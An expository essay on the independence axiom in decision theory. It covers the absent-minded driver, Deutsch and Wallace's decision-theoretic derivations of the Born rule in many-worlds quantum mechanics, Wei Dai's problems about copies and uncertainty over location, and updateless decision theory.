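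Piccione and Rubinstein answer that an agent may forget a detailed report and still remember what it decided to do, as an officer may be able to order the artillery to fire without being able to describe the enemy's position to them. That is possible, but then the agent can do more than the original problem allowed. It should have planned from the start to remember its guess, which would earn it 3 however the coin landed.

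None of this made Piccione and Rubinstein doubt which policy was best for the driver. In their first paper, they called commitment to the ex ante optimal policy obviously the normative rule. But they considered it unsettled how a driver who reasons afresh at an exit could arrive at that policy.

### Why the driver prefers to randomise

The driver's preferences over outcomes satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, including independence. Yet he strictly prefers continuing with probability 2/3 to both always continuing and always exiting. An expected utility maximiser never prefers a mixture of two lotteries to both of them, so the driver appears to violate betweenness.

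Preferring the randomised act does not violate independence, because that act is not a mixture of the two lotteries that the pure acts lead to. Such a mixture would give a 2/3 chance of the motel and a 1/3 chance of the disastrous area. Its expected payoff would be 2/3, which lies between the pure acts' payoffs of 0 and 1, as independence requires. The driver can get this mixture by randomising once in the bar. Randomising at each exit also gives him a chance of reaching home, which neither pure act does.

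In the triangle of lotteries, the horizontal axis is now the chance of the disastrous area and the vertical axis the chance of home. Always continuing is at (0, 0) and always exiting is at (1, 0). Shared randomisation gives the points on the straight line between them. Independent randomisation gives the points (1−p, p(1−p)), which form an arch above that line. The driver's indifference curves are parallel straight lines with slope (1 − 0)/(4 − 1) = 1/3, and the highest one he can reach touches the arch at (1/3, 2/9), where p = 2/3. Randomising helps the driver because the lotteries he can choose from lie on a curve, whereas the mother who wants to toss a coin for a treat has curved preferences over lotteries on a straight line.

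The driver ranks his randomised acts exactly by the quadratic utility rule. That rule averages a score φ over two independent draws from a lottery, and the driver's two exits are two actual draws from his randomised act. The score φ is 0 if he draws "exit" twice, 1 if he draws "continue" twice and 2 if the draws differ, since a differing pair is equally likely to take him home or to the disastrous area. The average is p² × 1 + 2p(1−p) × 2 = 4p − 3p², which is his expected utility. His ranking of acts therefore violates independence even though his ranking of lotteries over outcomes satisfies it. With more exits or more copies, the formula may contain higher powers of p.

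Isbell proved that a randomised policy can do better than every pure one only if the agent is absentminded. If no path passes through an information set more than once, expected utility is linear in the probabilities of the acts there, so some pure act does at least as well as any randomised one. If a path passes through an information set twice and requires a different act each time, we can give its outcome a utility of 1 and every other outcome 0. No pure policy can then reach the good outcome, but a randomised one sometimes will. Gilboa's formula is linear in p and in q separately, so neither of his agents ever strictly prefers to randomise. A strict preference for randomising appears only when p and q have to be equal.

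Unlike Sleeping Beauty, whose number of awakenings depends only on the coin, the driver affects how many decisions he makes by his own acts, as the forum post *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* points out. Piccione and Rubinstein saw this dependence on his acts as a possible way out of the paradox. In Savage's theory, the states that an agent is uncertain about must not depend on what it does, but whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he did at the first. They suggested that one might therefore reject maximising expected utility given one's beliefs at such an information set. In the bar, the driver could still use expected utility to compare whole policies, because each value of p gives an ordinary lottery over the disastrous area, home and the motel.

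## Axioms for an agent whose world branches (1999 to 2018)

The absent-minded driver may make two real decisions on one trip, but the trip has only one outcome. Under the Everett (many-worlds) interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement has several outcomes, and a different successor of the experimenter sees each one. One of the two main arguments for independence fails in such a world, because it assumes that only one branch of a lottery becomes real. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace nevertheless argued that a rational agent there must maximise expected utility, using probabilities taken from the physics.

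### A measurement with two outcomes

An electron's spin, measured along a given direction, comes out either up or down. Before the measurement, quantum mechanics assigns each result a number called an amplitude. By the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude, so amplitudes of √(2/3) for up and √(1/3) for down give probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. In textbook versions of the theory, the measurement produces one of the two results at random.

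In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed leaving out this random step. The theory's deterministic law then also governs the instrument and the experimenter, Alice. It puts the whole laboratory into a combination of two parts, one in which Alice sees up and one in which she sees down. Contact with the surroundings almost instantly stops the parts from affecting each other, a process called decoherence. Each part, called a branch, then behaves like a separate world. Unlike the branches of a decision tree, these branches all exist. A branch's weight is its squared amplitude, and when a branch splits, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the old one.

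Suppose Alice can bet on the spin before she measures it. Even if she knows the exact physical state and the law governing it, so that nothing about the world is uncertain, she still has to decide whether to bet. One of her successors will win and another will lose, so she must decide how much each one counts. It is not obvious that she should use the branch weights, which neither successor can feel.

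### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, set out to derive the Born rule from the rest of quantum mechanics and from principles of choice that don't mention probability. He considered games in which a measurement determines the player's payoff, expressed in units of utility. The value of a game is the sure payoff that the player finds exactly as good as playing. Besides transitive preferences, he assumed:

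- Additivity: two separate payoffs are as good as a single payoff equal to their sum.
- Substitutability: replacing part of a game with another game of the same value does not change the value of the whole.
- The zero-sum rule: if one side of a game is worth V, the side that pays out whatever the first receives is worth −V.

Suppose a game pays 2 for up and 6 for down, with equal amplitudes, and has value V. If the player must also hand over 8 whatever happens, the payoffs become −6 for up and −2 for down, and by additivity the game is worth V − 8. Someone on the other side of the original game gets −2 for up and −6 for down, which is worth −V by the zero-sum rule. These are the same two payoffs with the results swapped, and the swap makes no difference because the amplitudes are equal. So V − 8 = −V, and V is 4, the average of 2 and 6.

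Substitutability extends this to any number of results with equal amplitudes. If the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, a further measurement can split the heavier result into two results of weight 1/3 each, and the value is the average over the three results. A limiting argument covers irrational weights.

In *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999) replied that the derivation fails because it contains hidden assumptions about probability. The zero-sum rule also excludes, from the start, decision rules without independence. An agent that uses the rank-dependent rule with r(p) = p², and treats weights as probabilities, values an even gamble between −1 and 1 at −1/2. It gives the other side of the gamble the same value, so the two values add up to −1, whereas the zero-sum rule requires 0. Deutsch notes that the zero-sum rule is trivially true when a game has only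 one possible payoff, but that gives a risk-averse agent no reason to accept it when there are two.

### Wallace's axioms

Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, replaced Deutsch's assumptions with a longer list. An act is now any physical process the agent could set going, such as preparing a particle, measuring it and paying out a reward. Four axioms concern which acts are available:

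- Rewards: the agent can arrange for all its successors to receive any given reward.
- Splitting: it can split its branch into parts with any weights that add up to the whole.
- Erasure: it can erase the record of how it came by a reward, so that two branches with the same reward end up in the same physical state.
- Problem continuity: if an act is available, so are all sufficiently similar acts.

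The other six concern the agent's preferences:

- Ordering: the agent has complete and transitive preferences.
- Diachronic consistency: if all the agent's successors after an act would find one continuation at least as good as another, the agent does too. If some of them strictly prefer it, so does the agent.
- Microstate indifference: the agent does not care about microscopic differences within a branch.
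- Branching indifference: the agent does not care whether its branch splits, as long as all its successors keep the same reward.
- State supervenience: preferences between acts depend only on the physical states in which the acts leave the agent's branch.
- Solution continuity: a strict preference survives sufficiently small changes to the acts.

### From equal branches to the Born rule

Suppose up and down have equal weights. Bet A gives Alice a reward if the spin is up, and bet B gives her the same reward if it is down. After either bet, her successors can erase every trace of the spin. By branching indifference, they don't mind doing so, and so by diachronic consistency Alice doesn't mind either. Once the traces are gone, A and B have led to the same physical state, with the reward on one branch of weight 1/2 and no reward on the other. By state supervenience, A with erasure is as good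 as B with erasure, so A is as good as B.

For unequal weights, let bet C give the reward on a branch of weight 2/3. Bet D uses a particle with three equally weighted results and gives the reward on two of them. In C, the successor with the reward can split its branch into two of weight 1/3 each. The successor doesn't mind the split, by branching indifference, and neither does Alice, by diachronic consistency. C now gives the reward on two of three equally weighted branches, and erasure makes its final state the same as D's, so C is as good as D.

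Repeating such steps shows that only the total weight of each reward matters. Wallace then constructs utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, replacing each reward with an equally good split between the best reward and the worst. By the resulting theorem, Alice prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility, with weights as probabilities. Savage's theorem leaves both the utility function and the probabilities open, but here an agent that knows the weights has to use them as probabilities, so only the utility function is open.

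In *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Mandolesi (2015) found some formal problems in the proof and suggested corrections. In a sequel, Mandolesi (2018) criticised ambiguities in the proof's concepts and denied that it shows the Born rule to be rational for an agent in Everett's world. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008), in a version revised after Wallace's theorem appeared, objects that Wallace proves only that his assumptions imply the Born rule, so the case for the rule depends on whether to accept those assumptions.

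### Where independence comes from

Independence is not among the axioms, but it follows largely from diachronic consistency. Suppose branches of total weight p lead to a choice between L and M, and all other branches lead to N. If Alice's successors who face the choice prefer L to M, she must prefer the arrangement with L to the one with M. If they are indifferent between L and M, she must be indifferent between the two arrangements. Because only total weights matter, this requirement is the independence axiom with weights in place of probabilities. The argument closely resembles Hammond's theorem, with state supervenience and erasure in place of his equivalence premise.

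Suppose Alice has the rank-dependent preferences from the Allais example, with r(p) = p². Successors with a total weight of 0.89 get $1 million. The others, with weight 0.11, choose between $1 million and a split that gives $5 million on 10/11 of their weight and nothing on the rest. Before the branching, Alice wants them to take the million, because the two arrangements are Allais's A and B. Once they exist, they prefer the split, which scores about 1.65 for them, against 1 for the million. Alice's preferences therefore violate diachronic consistency, though they satisfy the other rationality axioms.

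The agent could avoid the conflict if her successors kept taking into account the branches they are not on, as Machina recommends for ordinary chance. State supervenience rules this out because it makes a successor's preferences depend only on its own branch. The usual objection to Machina, that events which did not happen should not matter, is much weaker here. In Everett's world the other branches did happen, and they contain people who share the successor's past, although the successor cannot affect them.

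### Counting branches

The most popular alternative to the Born rule gives every branch equal weight, which seems fair because each branch contains one successor and no successor can detect its branch's squared amplitude.

Suppose Alice values bets by counting branches, giving each one equal weight. She measures a spin and gets a reward of utility 1 if it is up. The measurement produces two branches, so the bet is worth 1/2. If the successor who gets the reward then makes another two-way measurement, two of the three branches have the reward, and the bet is worth 2/3. That successor is indifferent to the extra measurement, but Alice prefers in advance that it happen. Counting branches therefore cannot satisfy both branching indifference and diachronic consistency.

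Wallace's more basic objection is that branches have no definite number. Decoherence separates them gradually, and a finer description of the same physical state contains more of them. But the total weight of the branches where the spin is up hardly depends on how finely one divides them.

In the unpublished paper *Three kinds of branching universe*, Wallace (2005) asked which features of quantum mechanics the argument needs. He says he may no longer endorse the paper. A minimal branching universe consists only of a tree of branches. If it splits just once, into two branches, erasure makes a bet on either branch lead to the same final state, so the agent must treat the branches equally. In a single split into N branches, each counts for 1/N. Now suppose a coin toss splits the world into heads and tails, and a second toss splits the heads branch in two. Heads counts for 1/2 if the agent takes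 the tosses in turn, but it would count for 2/3 if the same three branches had arisen in one split. Because the final states after erasure are the same in both cases, Wallace concludes that no rational strategy exists in a minimal universe where branches keep splitting.

In a weighted universe, every branch also has a weight, and when a branch splits, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the original. The contradiction disappears, because the three final branches cannot all have equal weight if heads and tails did. However, it is unclear why anyone should care about weights. If Alice had a device that displayed the weight of her branch, the reading would be irrelevant to anything she wants.

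In quantum mechanics, branching is emergent, and branches are an approximate description of a universe that does not branch at the fundamental level. No finest description exists, so the agent cannot care about how many successors it has. There is also no single branch whose weight a device could display. Only events such as "the spin is up" have weights. This removes the worry about the device, but it does not explain why an agent should care about an event's weight.

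### Rival ways of caring about successors

Several critics proposed other rules, mostly to show that the Born rule is not compulsory. The philosopher David Albert suggested, as a deliberately silly example, multiplying each branch's weight by the agent's body mass there, because there is more of the agent on branches where it is fatter. Wallace replied that this rule violates diachronic consistency. Albert's agent doesn't care about dieting as such, but it wants its successors to gain weight on good branches and lose it on bad ones, and its successors have no reason to do so.

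Huw Price proposed that an agent treat its successors as a just ruler treats subjects, so that great benefits to some do not excuse the suffering of one. Wallace answers that an agent can express much of this concern by giving bad outcomes a much lower utility. If it refuses to accept any suffering on any branch, however small the branch's weight, it violates continuity. Wallace does not discuss rules between these two, which only diachronic consistency excludes. One example is the rank-dependent rule above, which gives extra importance to the worst-off successors without rejecting every option in which one suffers.

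Adam Elga imagined a student who slightly prefers physics to history but would most like to study physics on some branches and history on others. The case has the same structure as the mother's coin toss, and Wallace gives the usual answer. If the student on a history branch would switch to physics given the chance, the student's preferences are inconsistent over time. If the student would not switch, studying history as part of the plan is a different reward from studying history otherwise.

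Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, accepts the inconsistency and denies that it is irrational. Someone may want both a king and a beggar among their successors while knowing that the beggar would try to become king. Kent also considers agents who rank options by the utility at a chosen percentile of the weight, such as the median. Suppose such an agent can earn money by standing in a radiation field that kills it on 1% of the remaining weight every second. It accepts for one second, and again for each second after, but refuses to commit to an hour. He admits that this somewhat supports diachronic consistency, but he finds the percentile rule sensible when decisions are separate.

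Wallace grants that it may be callous, but not irrational, to make a copy of oneself, send it on an unpleasant errand and stop it from shirking. He considers branching different because it happens trillions of times a second, and an agent in conflict with all its successors could not carry out any plan. Kent responds that people still manage to act even though their values change all the time. His reply shows that agency can survive some inconsistency, but occasional changes of mind are much less disruptive than a rule that sets an agent against its successors at every split.

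Kent's strongest criticism concerns the ordering axiom. The weight of an event is only approximately defined, so which of two acts is better can depend on an arbitrary choice of where to draw branch boundaries. The agent can't call such acts equally good, because in a long series each act might be indistinguishable from the next even though the first is clearly better than the last. Kent therefore thinks it is a double standard to reject branch counting as too vague. Weights are much less vague than branch numbers, but the theorem assumes a complete ordering, and an approximate version would need its own proof. Kent adds that the agent could count successors by what they remember instead of counting branches.

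Branches with very low weight also cause practical trouble for an agent that follows the Born rule. The agent has to search for them, because a single branch with weight 10⁻²⁵ and utility −10³⁰ lowers expected utility by 100,000. Kent credits the physicist Wojciech Zurek with a further worry, that the account of how branches emerge already relies on squared amplitudes to determine which behaviour is typical, so the argument may assume part of its conclusion.

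Wilson (2013), in *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, calls branching indifference one of Wallace's most controversial premises and offers another defence of it. He treats each Everett world as a separate possible world, only one of which is actual for any given agent. An agent's uncertainty about a measurement would then be ordinary uncertainty about which world is its own. If Wilson is right, the Everettian picture is a less useful model for agents with copies, since no agent in it really has several successors.

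### Sebens and Carroll's derivation

The philosopher Charles Sebens and the physicist Sean Carroll derived the Born rule from a principle about belief instead of preference. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014, journal version 2018) begins just after a measurement. Decoherence in a typical instrument takes less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a thought takes tens of milliseconds, so an observer, Alice, splits before she notices the result. Each copy can then be unsure which branch it is on, even if it knows everything about the universe as a whole. This is called self-locating uncertainty.

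By their principle, her confidence in each result should depend only on the combined physical state of herself and the detector. Changes elsewhere are irrelevant. Suppose up and down have equal weights, and a second display shows a heart for up and a diamond for down. Compare this with a set-up where the second display is wired the other way round:

- The rewiring does not affect Alice or the first detector, so her confidence in down is the same in both set-ups.
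- Considered together with Alice, the second display is also in the same state in both set-ups, so her confidence in a heart is the same too.
- A heart means up in the original set-up and down in the rewired one.

Her credence in up in the original set-up therefore equals her credence in down in the rewired one, which equals her credence in down in the original, so up and down each have credence 1/2 in the original. If up instead has weight 2/3, extra displays can divide it into two branches of weight 1/3 each. Similar comparisons give all three branches equal credence, so her credence in up is 2/3.

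The principle also rules out branch counting. Suppose Alice has not looked at her result, and her colleague Bob makes a second measurement only if hers came out "up". When Bob measures, counting branches would lower her confidence in "down" from 1/2 to 1/3, though nothing has happened to her or her detector. Sebens and Carroll object that the cause of this change is irrelevant to her question. They do not object to the change over time as such, which they consider common in problems with copies.

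They call their derivation provisional because the change in the number of copies could turn out to matter. The derivation also assumes that Alice splits as soon as any part of the world does. The mathematics equally allows a description in which there is only one Alice until the result reaches her, so she can't be uncertain about which copy she is. Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty in the Universal Wave Function?*, doubts that such uncertainty makes sense in Everett's theory.

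Even if the derivation succeeds, it fixes the agent's beliefs but not the rule it uses to evaluate bets. An agent could give up a credence of 2/3 and still apply the rank-dependent rule. Wallace's theorem excludes this, but it assumes diachronic consistency.

### Ordinary duplicates

A machine that makes exact copies of a person produces no amplitudes. Sebens and Carroll extend their principle to this case by adding that each copy's location in space and time does not matter. Their example, from Elga, is Dr Evil, who learns that someone on Earth has made a perfect replica of him and his lunar base. Swapping two physically identical bases changes nothing, so he should give each location credence 1/2. By the same argument, each of N exact copies gets credence 1/N. These credences are conditional on what the world is like, so they don't settle how confident Sleeping Beauty should be in heads.

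Wallace's axioms carry over less well. His defence of branching indifference relies on splitting being constant and impossible to count, whereas anyone can count the people who leave a duplicating machine. Suppose the machine copies an agent into Left and Right and then copies Left again. Each of these rules satisfies two of Wallace's three main axioms and violates the other:

| Rule | Axiom it violates |
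|---|---|
| Add up the utilities of everyone at the end | Branching indifference, because copying someone who has a reward creates more value |
| Average the utilities of everyone at the end | Diachronic consistency, because Left does not care about being copied again but the original agent may |
| Divide each person's weight equally at every copying, so that Right counts for 1/2 and the two copies of Left for 1/4 each | State supervenience, because each would count for 1/3 if the machine had made all three at once |

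The contradiction in the minimal universe therefore rules out only strategies that satisfy all three axioms. Adding up utilities seems to be a counterexample to Wallace's claim that giving up branching indifference would not help. He left the proof of that claim as an exercise.

If the machine makes a fixed number of copies all at once, adding and averaging rank every option alike. Symmetry requires the agent to treat the copies equally, but that still doesn't single out one rule. With two copies, an agent could give the worse-off copy's utility a weight of 3/4 and the better-off copy's a weight of 1/4. It would then prefer 1.5 for each copy to 0 for one and 4 for the other, while an agent that averages would prefer the reverse. This rule treats the copies alike, is continuous, and always assigns a higher value when one copy does better.

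Wallace excludes such rules by assuming in his proof that every successor can split again in any proportion, which lets the agent exchange a sure reward for an equally good split. An agent with a fixed number of duplicates can't make this exchange. Ordinary lotteries could replace the splits, but the proof would then require independence for ordinary chance, or premises that imply it.

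## Why independence fails for uncertainty about location (2009 to 2010)

Two copies of an agent in the same world can affect each other, unlike successors that have split onto different Everett branches. One copy may use up something the other needs, or the value of an outcome may depend on what both do. Wei Dai argued in June 2009 that expected utility theory may break down for this reason when an agent is uncertain which copy it is. Two months later he proposed a decision theory in which the agent never has to consider which copy it is.

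### Interaction between locations

Independence lets an expected utility maximiser score an option separately in each possible state of the world and then average the scores. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Dai accepts this for ordinary uncertainty, because only one state is actual. But if an agent does the same with its possible locations, it is averaging over places that all exist, and what happens in one can interact with what happens in another.

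The interaction may be physical, as in a commenter's example on the post of a room with two buttons. Each press of button X pays $100 with probability p. Button Y pays $150 with probability p, but it can pay only once. The agent enters the room twice, pressing one button each time, and forgets the first visit before the second. It can't tell the visits apart, so unless it can randomise, it presses the same button both times. Pressing X twice earns $200p on average. Pressing Y twice earns $150 if at least one press succeeds, which has probability 2p − p². Y is therefore better if p is below 2/3, and X is better if p is above that. At p = 0.9, X earns $180 on average and Y earns $148.50.

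On a single visit, the agent seems to be choosing between a chance p of $100 and the same chance of $150, and independence requires it to rank these the same way for every p. The commenter argues that Y offers less than a chance p of $150, because an earlier press may already have taken the prize. Averaged over the two visits, the chance is p(1 − p/2). The consequences of pressing Y on this visit are undefined until we specify what the agent does on the other one.

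The locations may also interact through the agent's preferences. Each location then has definite consequences, but how good they are depends on what happens at the others, so the utility of a choice at one location is undefined.

Dai adds that the axiom's formula, pA + (1−p)C, stops making sense when p is the probability of being at a certain location. Normally, A stands for what happens in one possible world and C for what happens in another. Here A would have to stand for what happens at that location, but a world has no sharp boundaries between its locations. If A still stands for everything that happens in the world, the formula describes two different histories of the same world.

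### The vaccine buttons

In Dai's own example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works, so you should press C.

Dai gives no probabilities, but suppose that exactly one of the vaccines works and that each is equally likely to work. The chance of success is then 1/2 if both copies get the same vaccine and 1 if they get different ones. When each copy tosses its own coin and presses A with probability p, they get different vaccines with probability 2p(1−p), so the chance of success is 1/2 + p(1−p).

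| What the two copies do | Chance that at least one is protected |
|---|---|
| Both press A, or both press B | 1/2 |
| One coin toss decides whether both press A or both press B | 1/2 |
| Each presses A with probability p, using its own coin | 1/2 + p(1−p), which is at most 3/4 |
| Both press C | 1 |

To derive a violation of independence, let A and B stand for "I get vaccine A" and "I get vaccine B", and let q be your probability of being the original. Independence implies that A is better than B exactly when qA + (1−q)A is better than qB + (1−q)A, and also exactly when qA + (1−q)B is better than qB + (1−q)B. So if changing the original's vaccine from B to A is an improvement when the clone gets B, it must also be an improvement when the clone gets A. But the change raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 1 if the clone gets B, and lowers it from 1 to 1/2 if the clone gets A.

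One commenter objected that Dai's derivation assumes you prefer A to B, even though Dai had said that such a preference makes no sense here. The derivation doesn't need this assumption. Independence makes both comparisons equivalent to the comparison between A and B, so they must agree whichever way that comparison goes. Someone who denies that A and B can be compared avoids the contradiction, but only by giving up completeness for these local outcomes.

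### A game between copies

Another commenter restated the problem without copies. Two people sit in separate rooms with buttons labelled "1", "2" and "my room number". Neither knows their own room number, but both know the numbers differ. Each gets $100 if the buttons they press correspond to different numbers. Both should obviously press "my room number", and the commenter asked what was interesting about this.

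Dai agreed that the paradox disappears in this version, because game theory accounts for how the players' choices interact. But he pointed out that the solution never uses the probability of being in a particular room. The standard approach can't solve the problem by averaging over locations, although it should be able to, since it treats uncertainty about location like any other uncertainty.

Describing outcomes globally also restores independence. Pressing C is then certain to lead to "one of us gets A and the other gets B", which has utility 1. This outcome isn't a mixture of "both get A" and "both get B", so preferring C to both of the other buttons is consistent with independence. Dai anticipated this answer in the post. However, each button now has the same consequences whichever copy you are, so the probability of being the original has no role in the decision.

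He concluded that "the probability of being at a location" would need a new meaning based on its use in some extended decision theory. Until then, he thought, it was not completely clear what people disagree about when they argue over Sleeping Beauty. A few commenters answered that a complete description of the world should say which person in it you are, which would leave no uncertainty about location. This doesn't solve the problem, as another commenter replied, because if someone ran a copy of your mind on a computer and erased its memory, the copy would have to choose without knowing which person it was.

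Dai revised part of his view in 2024. Pressing C is strong evidence that your copy does too. On the evidential theory, C therefore leads to one copy getting A and the other getting B, and preferring C does not violate independence. Dai thought he had been assuming the causal theory in 2009. If you consider only what you cause by pressing C, it seems to give you an even chance of vaccine A or vaccine B, and you should not strictly prefer that chance to getting either vaccine for certain. He suggested that the vaccine example might be a stronger objection to causal decision theory than to independence, while the argument from physical interaction might still work.

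A causal agent can also have a reason to press C, as long as it considers what happens to both copies. Suppose you are equally likely to be the original or the clone, and you think your copy will press C with probability c and is otherwise equally likely to press A or B. Pressing A or B then succeeds with probability 3/4, and pressing C succeeds with probability 3/4 + c/4. C is better whenever c is above zero, because you are certain to get different vaccines if you both press it. The causal theory therefore violates independence here only if its outcomes don't include which vaccine the copy gets. The argument from physical interaction has the same weakness, since an agent that prefers X to Y at p = 0.9 is maximising its total winnings.

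This calculation does use the probability of being the original, because it evaluates one copy's choice at a time and holds the other copy's choice fixed.

### The general formula for copies

Dai and his commenters did not work out a general formula, but the algebra is short. Suppose n copies each choose independently from the same randomised act, which gives each act a the probability p(a). Let u(a₁, …, aₙ) be the utility of the whole outcome if the first copy does a₁, the second does a₂, and so on. The expected utility of the randomised act is

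V = the sum, over all combinations of acts, of p(a₁) × p(a₂) × … × p(aₙ) × u(a₁, …, aₙ).

Each term multiplies n probabilities together, so V is a polynomial of degree n in the probabilities of the acts. With two copies, V is the sum of p(a)p(b)φ(a, b), where φ(a, b) is the average of u(a, b) and u(b, a). This is the quadratic utility rule. For the vaccines, φ is 1/2 if both copies press A or both press B, and 1 otherwise. The formula gives p²/2 + (1−p)²/2 + 2p(1−p) = 1/2 + p(1−p), as before. The absent-minded driver's 4p − 3p² is another example of the rule.

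The ranking of randomised acts therefore need not satisfy independence, even though the agent ranks lotteries over whole outcomes by expected utility. If one coin toss determines what every copy does, V is instead the sum of p(a)u(a, a, …, a), which is linear in the probabilities, so independence holds for randomised acts too.

It also holds under independent randomisation if each copy makes a separate contribution to the total. Suppose u(a₁, …, aₙ) = f₁(a₁) + … + fₙ(aₙ). The first copy's expected contribution is the sum of p(a)f₁(a), and similarly for the others, so

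V = the sum of p(a) × [f₁(a) + … + fₙ(a)].

Dividing by n gives the average contribution of a copy, which equals the expected utility of an agent with a 1/n chance of being each copy. This is the case where a probability of being at a location has a clear use. For example, if the copies place separate bets and value their combined winnings linearly, each can choose as if it were a randomly selected copy that cared only about its own bet.

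A comment in the thread makes a similar point by counting possibilities. Two players with three buttons each have nine possible pairs of choices, and a preference may assign a separate value to each pair. An agent that averages over locations uses only six numbers, one for each button in each room, and the probability of being a given player corresponds to the total weight on that player's three numbers. Six numbers are enough if the value of each pair is the sum of the two players' contributions. The vaccine example doesn't meet this condition. If it did, the utilities of "both A" and "both B" would have the same total as the utilities of the two ways of giving the copies different vaccines, but the first total is 1 and the second is 2.

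Interaction between copies doesn't always make independence fail. Suppose two copies each perform one step of a job, and the job succeeds only if both steps do. If method a succeeds with probability f(a), the utility of using methods a and b is f(a)f(b), and the formula becomes

V = (the sum of p(a)f(a))².

Since f is positive, V rises exactly when the sum in brackets does, so the agent ranks randomised acts by the expected value of f. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the better method scores 0.81, the worse one 0.36, and an even mixture 0.75², or about 0.56, which is between them. The utilities aren't additive, but the ranking still satisfies independence. This result requires f to be positive and the same for both copies. If the original has to do a and the clone has to do b, the product is p(1−p), and the agent prefers an even mixture to either act.

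### Extending the argument to possible worlds

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, replied to Dai that the problem affects every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can trade with each other. He called independence an approximation that fails once agents can reason well about what their counterparts in other possible worlds would do.

In an example from the thread, a fair coin determines whether the world will contain agent A or agent B. Each can produce either a small amount of what it values or a larger amount of what the other values, say 1 unit or 3. If each agent would produce what it values itself, then before the toss the expected amount is 1/2 unit of what A values and 1/2 unit of what B values. If each would produce what the other values, both expected amounts rise to 3/2. Both agents therefore do better in expectation if they follow a policy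 of working for each other, even though they will never meet.

One reader objected that A cannot produce anything of value to B in a world that doesn't contain B. The reader accepted the reply that people do care about worlds without them, since hardly anyone would take a penny a day for life in exchange for everyone else being tortured after their death. Another commenter objected that the example is just a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each does better by defecting, and that placing the players in different worlds does not explain why they would cooperate. This objection is harder to answer because, although the example shows that cooperation is better for both, A gains by cooperating only if B's choice depends on A's, and nothing in the set-up guarantees that.

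The example is also consistent with independence as a rule for evaluating whole policies, since the comparison between 1/2 and 3/2 uses ordinary expected values. But it conflicts with tree consequentialism, because A's best choice after the toss depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

Dai drew a more limited conclusion from the exchange. He suggested that an agent can assign probabilities to ordinary observations if its preferences over strategies satisfy certain conditions. The main condition is the independence axiom, which requires that what the agent wants to happen in one branch does not depend on what happens in another.

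### Updateless decision theory

In August 2009, Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which built these ideas into what was later called updateless decision theory. He describes an artificial agent whose program S takes an input X (all of the agent's memories and sensory data) and returns an output Y (the agent's decision). Any computation that runs S on X returns the same output, so if two copies of the agent have the same memories and observations, S's output is the decision for both.

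The universe, or any universe the agent thinks it might be in, is itself represented as a program that runs S at one or more points. To choose an output, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with a list of the programs it cares about, P₁, P₂ and so on.
2. For each possible output Y, it estimates how all these programs would run if S returned Y on input X. The result is a vector ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩, where E₁ is a complete history of P₁, E₂ is a complete history of P₂, and so on.
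3. It usually can't work out these histories exactly, so it assigns probabilities to the possible vectors.
4. It returns the output with the highest expected utility, using a utility function U defined on whole vectors.

An agent in the vaccine problem would consider a single program that runs S twice. If S returns C, then in the resulting history one copy gets vaccine A and the other gets vaccine B. The agent doesn't need a probability of being the original, because it never considers one copy's outcome separately.

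The theory doesn't require probabilities for the possible universes either. If the agent values each universe separately, U might be 0.7u₁(E₁) + 0.3u₂(E₂), and the weights act as a prior, a probability distribution held before any observation. But suppose the agent wants a certain species to survive in at least one of two possible universes and doesn't care whether it survives in both. No pair of weights can express this preference, because the value of survival in one universe depends on what happens in the other, just as the value of a vaccine depends on what the other copy gets.

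Even if the agent values the worlds separately, its preferences don't determine its prior. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 with utility functions u₁ and u₂ give the same total as weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with utility functions 1.4u₁ and 0.6u₂. A unique prior requires a further assumption about how to compare utilities across worlds.

The agent also doesn't update its prior when it makes an observation. It can ignore a program that never runs S on the input it has received, unless something else in that program, such as a predictor's forecast, depends on S's output. In ordinary problems, this leads to the same choices as updating. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one by one, and before each draw the agent states the probability that the ball will be red, with a score that rewards accuracy. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion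 of red balls left in the urn, so the agent says 1/2 at first and 4/9 after a red ball, as an agent that updates its beliefs would.

### Choosing a whole policy

In the first version of the theory, the agent chose one output at a time, and Dai corrected this in February 2010. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example of the problem. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and asks it to choose between $10 and $20. They also simulate what it would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ.

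Suppose the agent sees heads and believes that it would have chosen $20 after tails with probability s, whatever it chooses now. Choosing $20 is then worth 20s on average, and choosing $10 is worth 10(1−s). The agent will therefore choose $10 if s is below 1/3. If it reasons the same way after tails, its choices will match and it will get $10, though it could have had $20. The corrected version compares complete policies. Choosing $20 after both results is worth $20, choosing $10 after both is worth $10, and making a different choice after each is worth nothing, so the agent chooses $20.

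The absent-minded driver had a similar problem, because a plan could be optimal given what he did at the other exit and still be worse than a different plan. Choosing a whole policy solves this problem for the updateless agent too.

It leaves open whether the agent should maximise expected utility. Dai's original formula averages over the vectors that might result from an output, but he called this a placeholder until someone worked out how to handle mathematical uncertainty. Mathematical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what the agent already knows, such as the result of a long calculation. In a 2026 comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, he wrote that the problem was still open as far as he knew.

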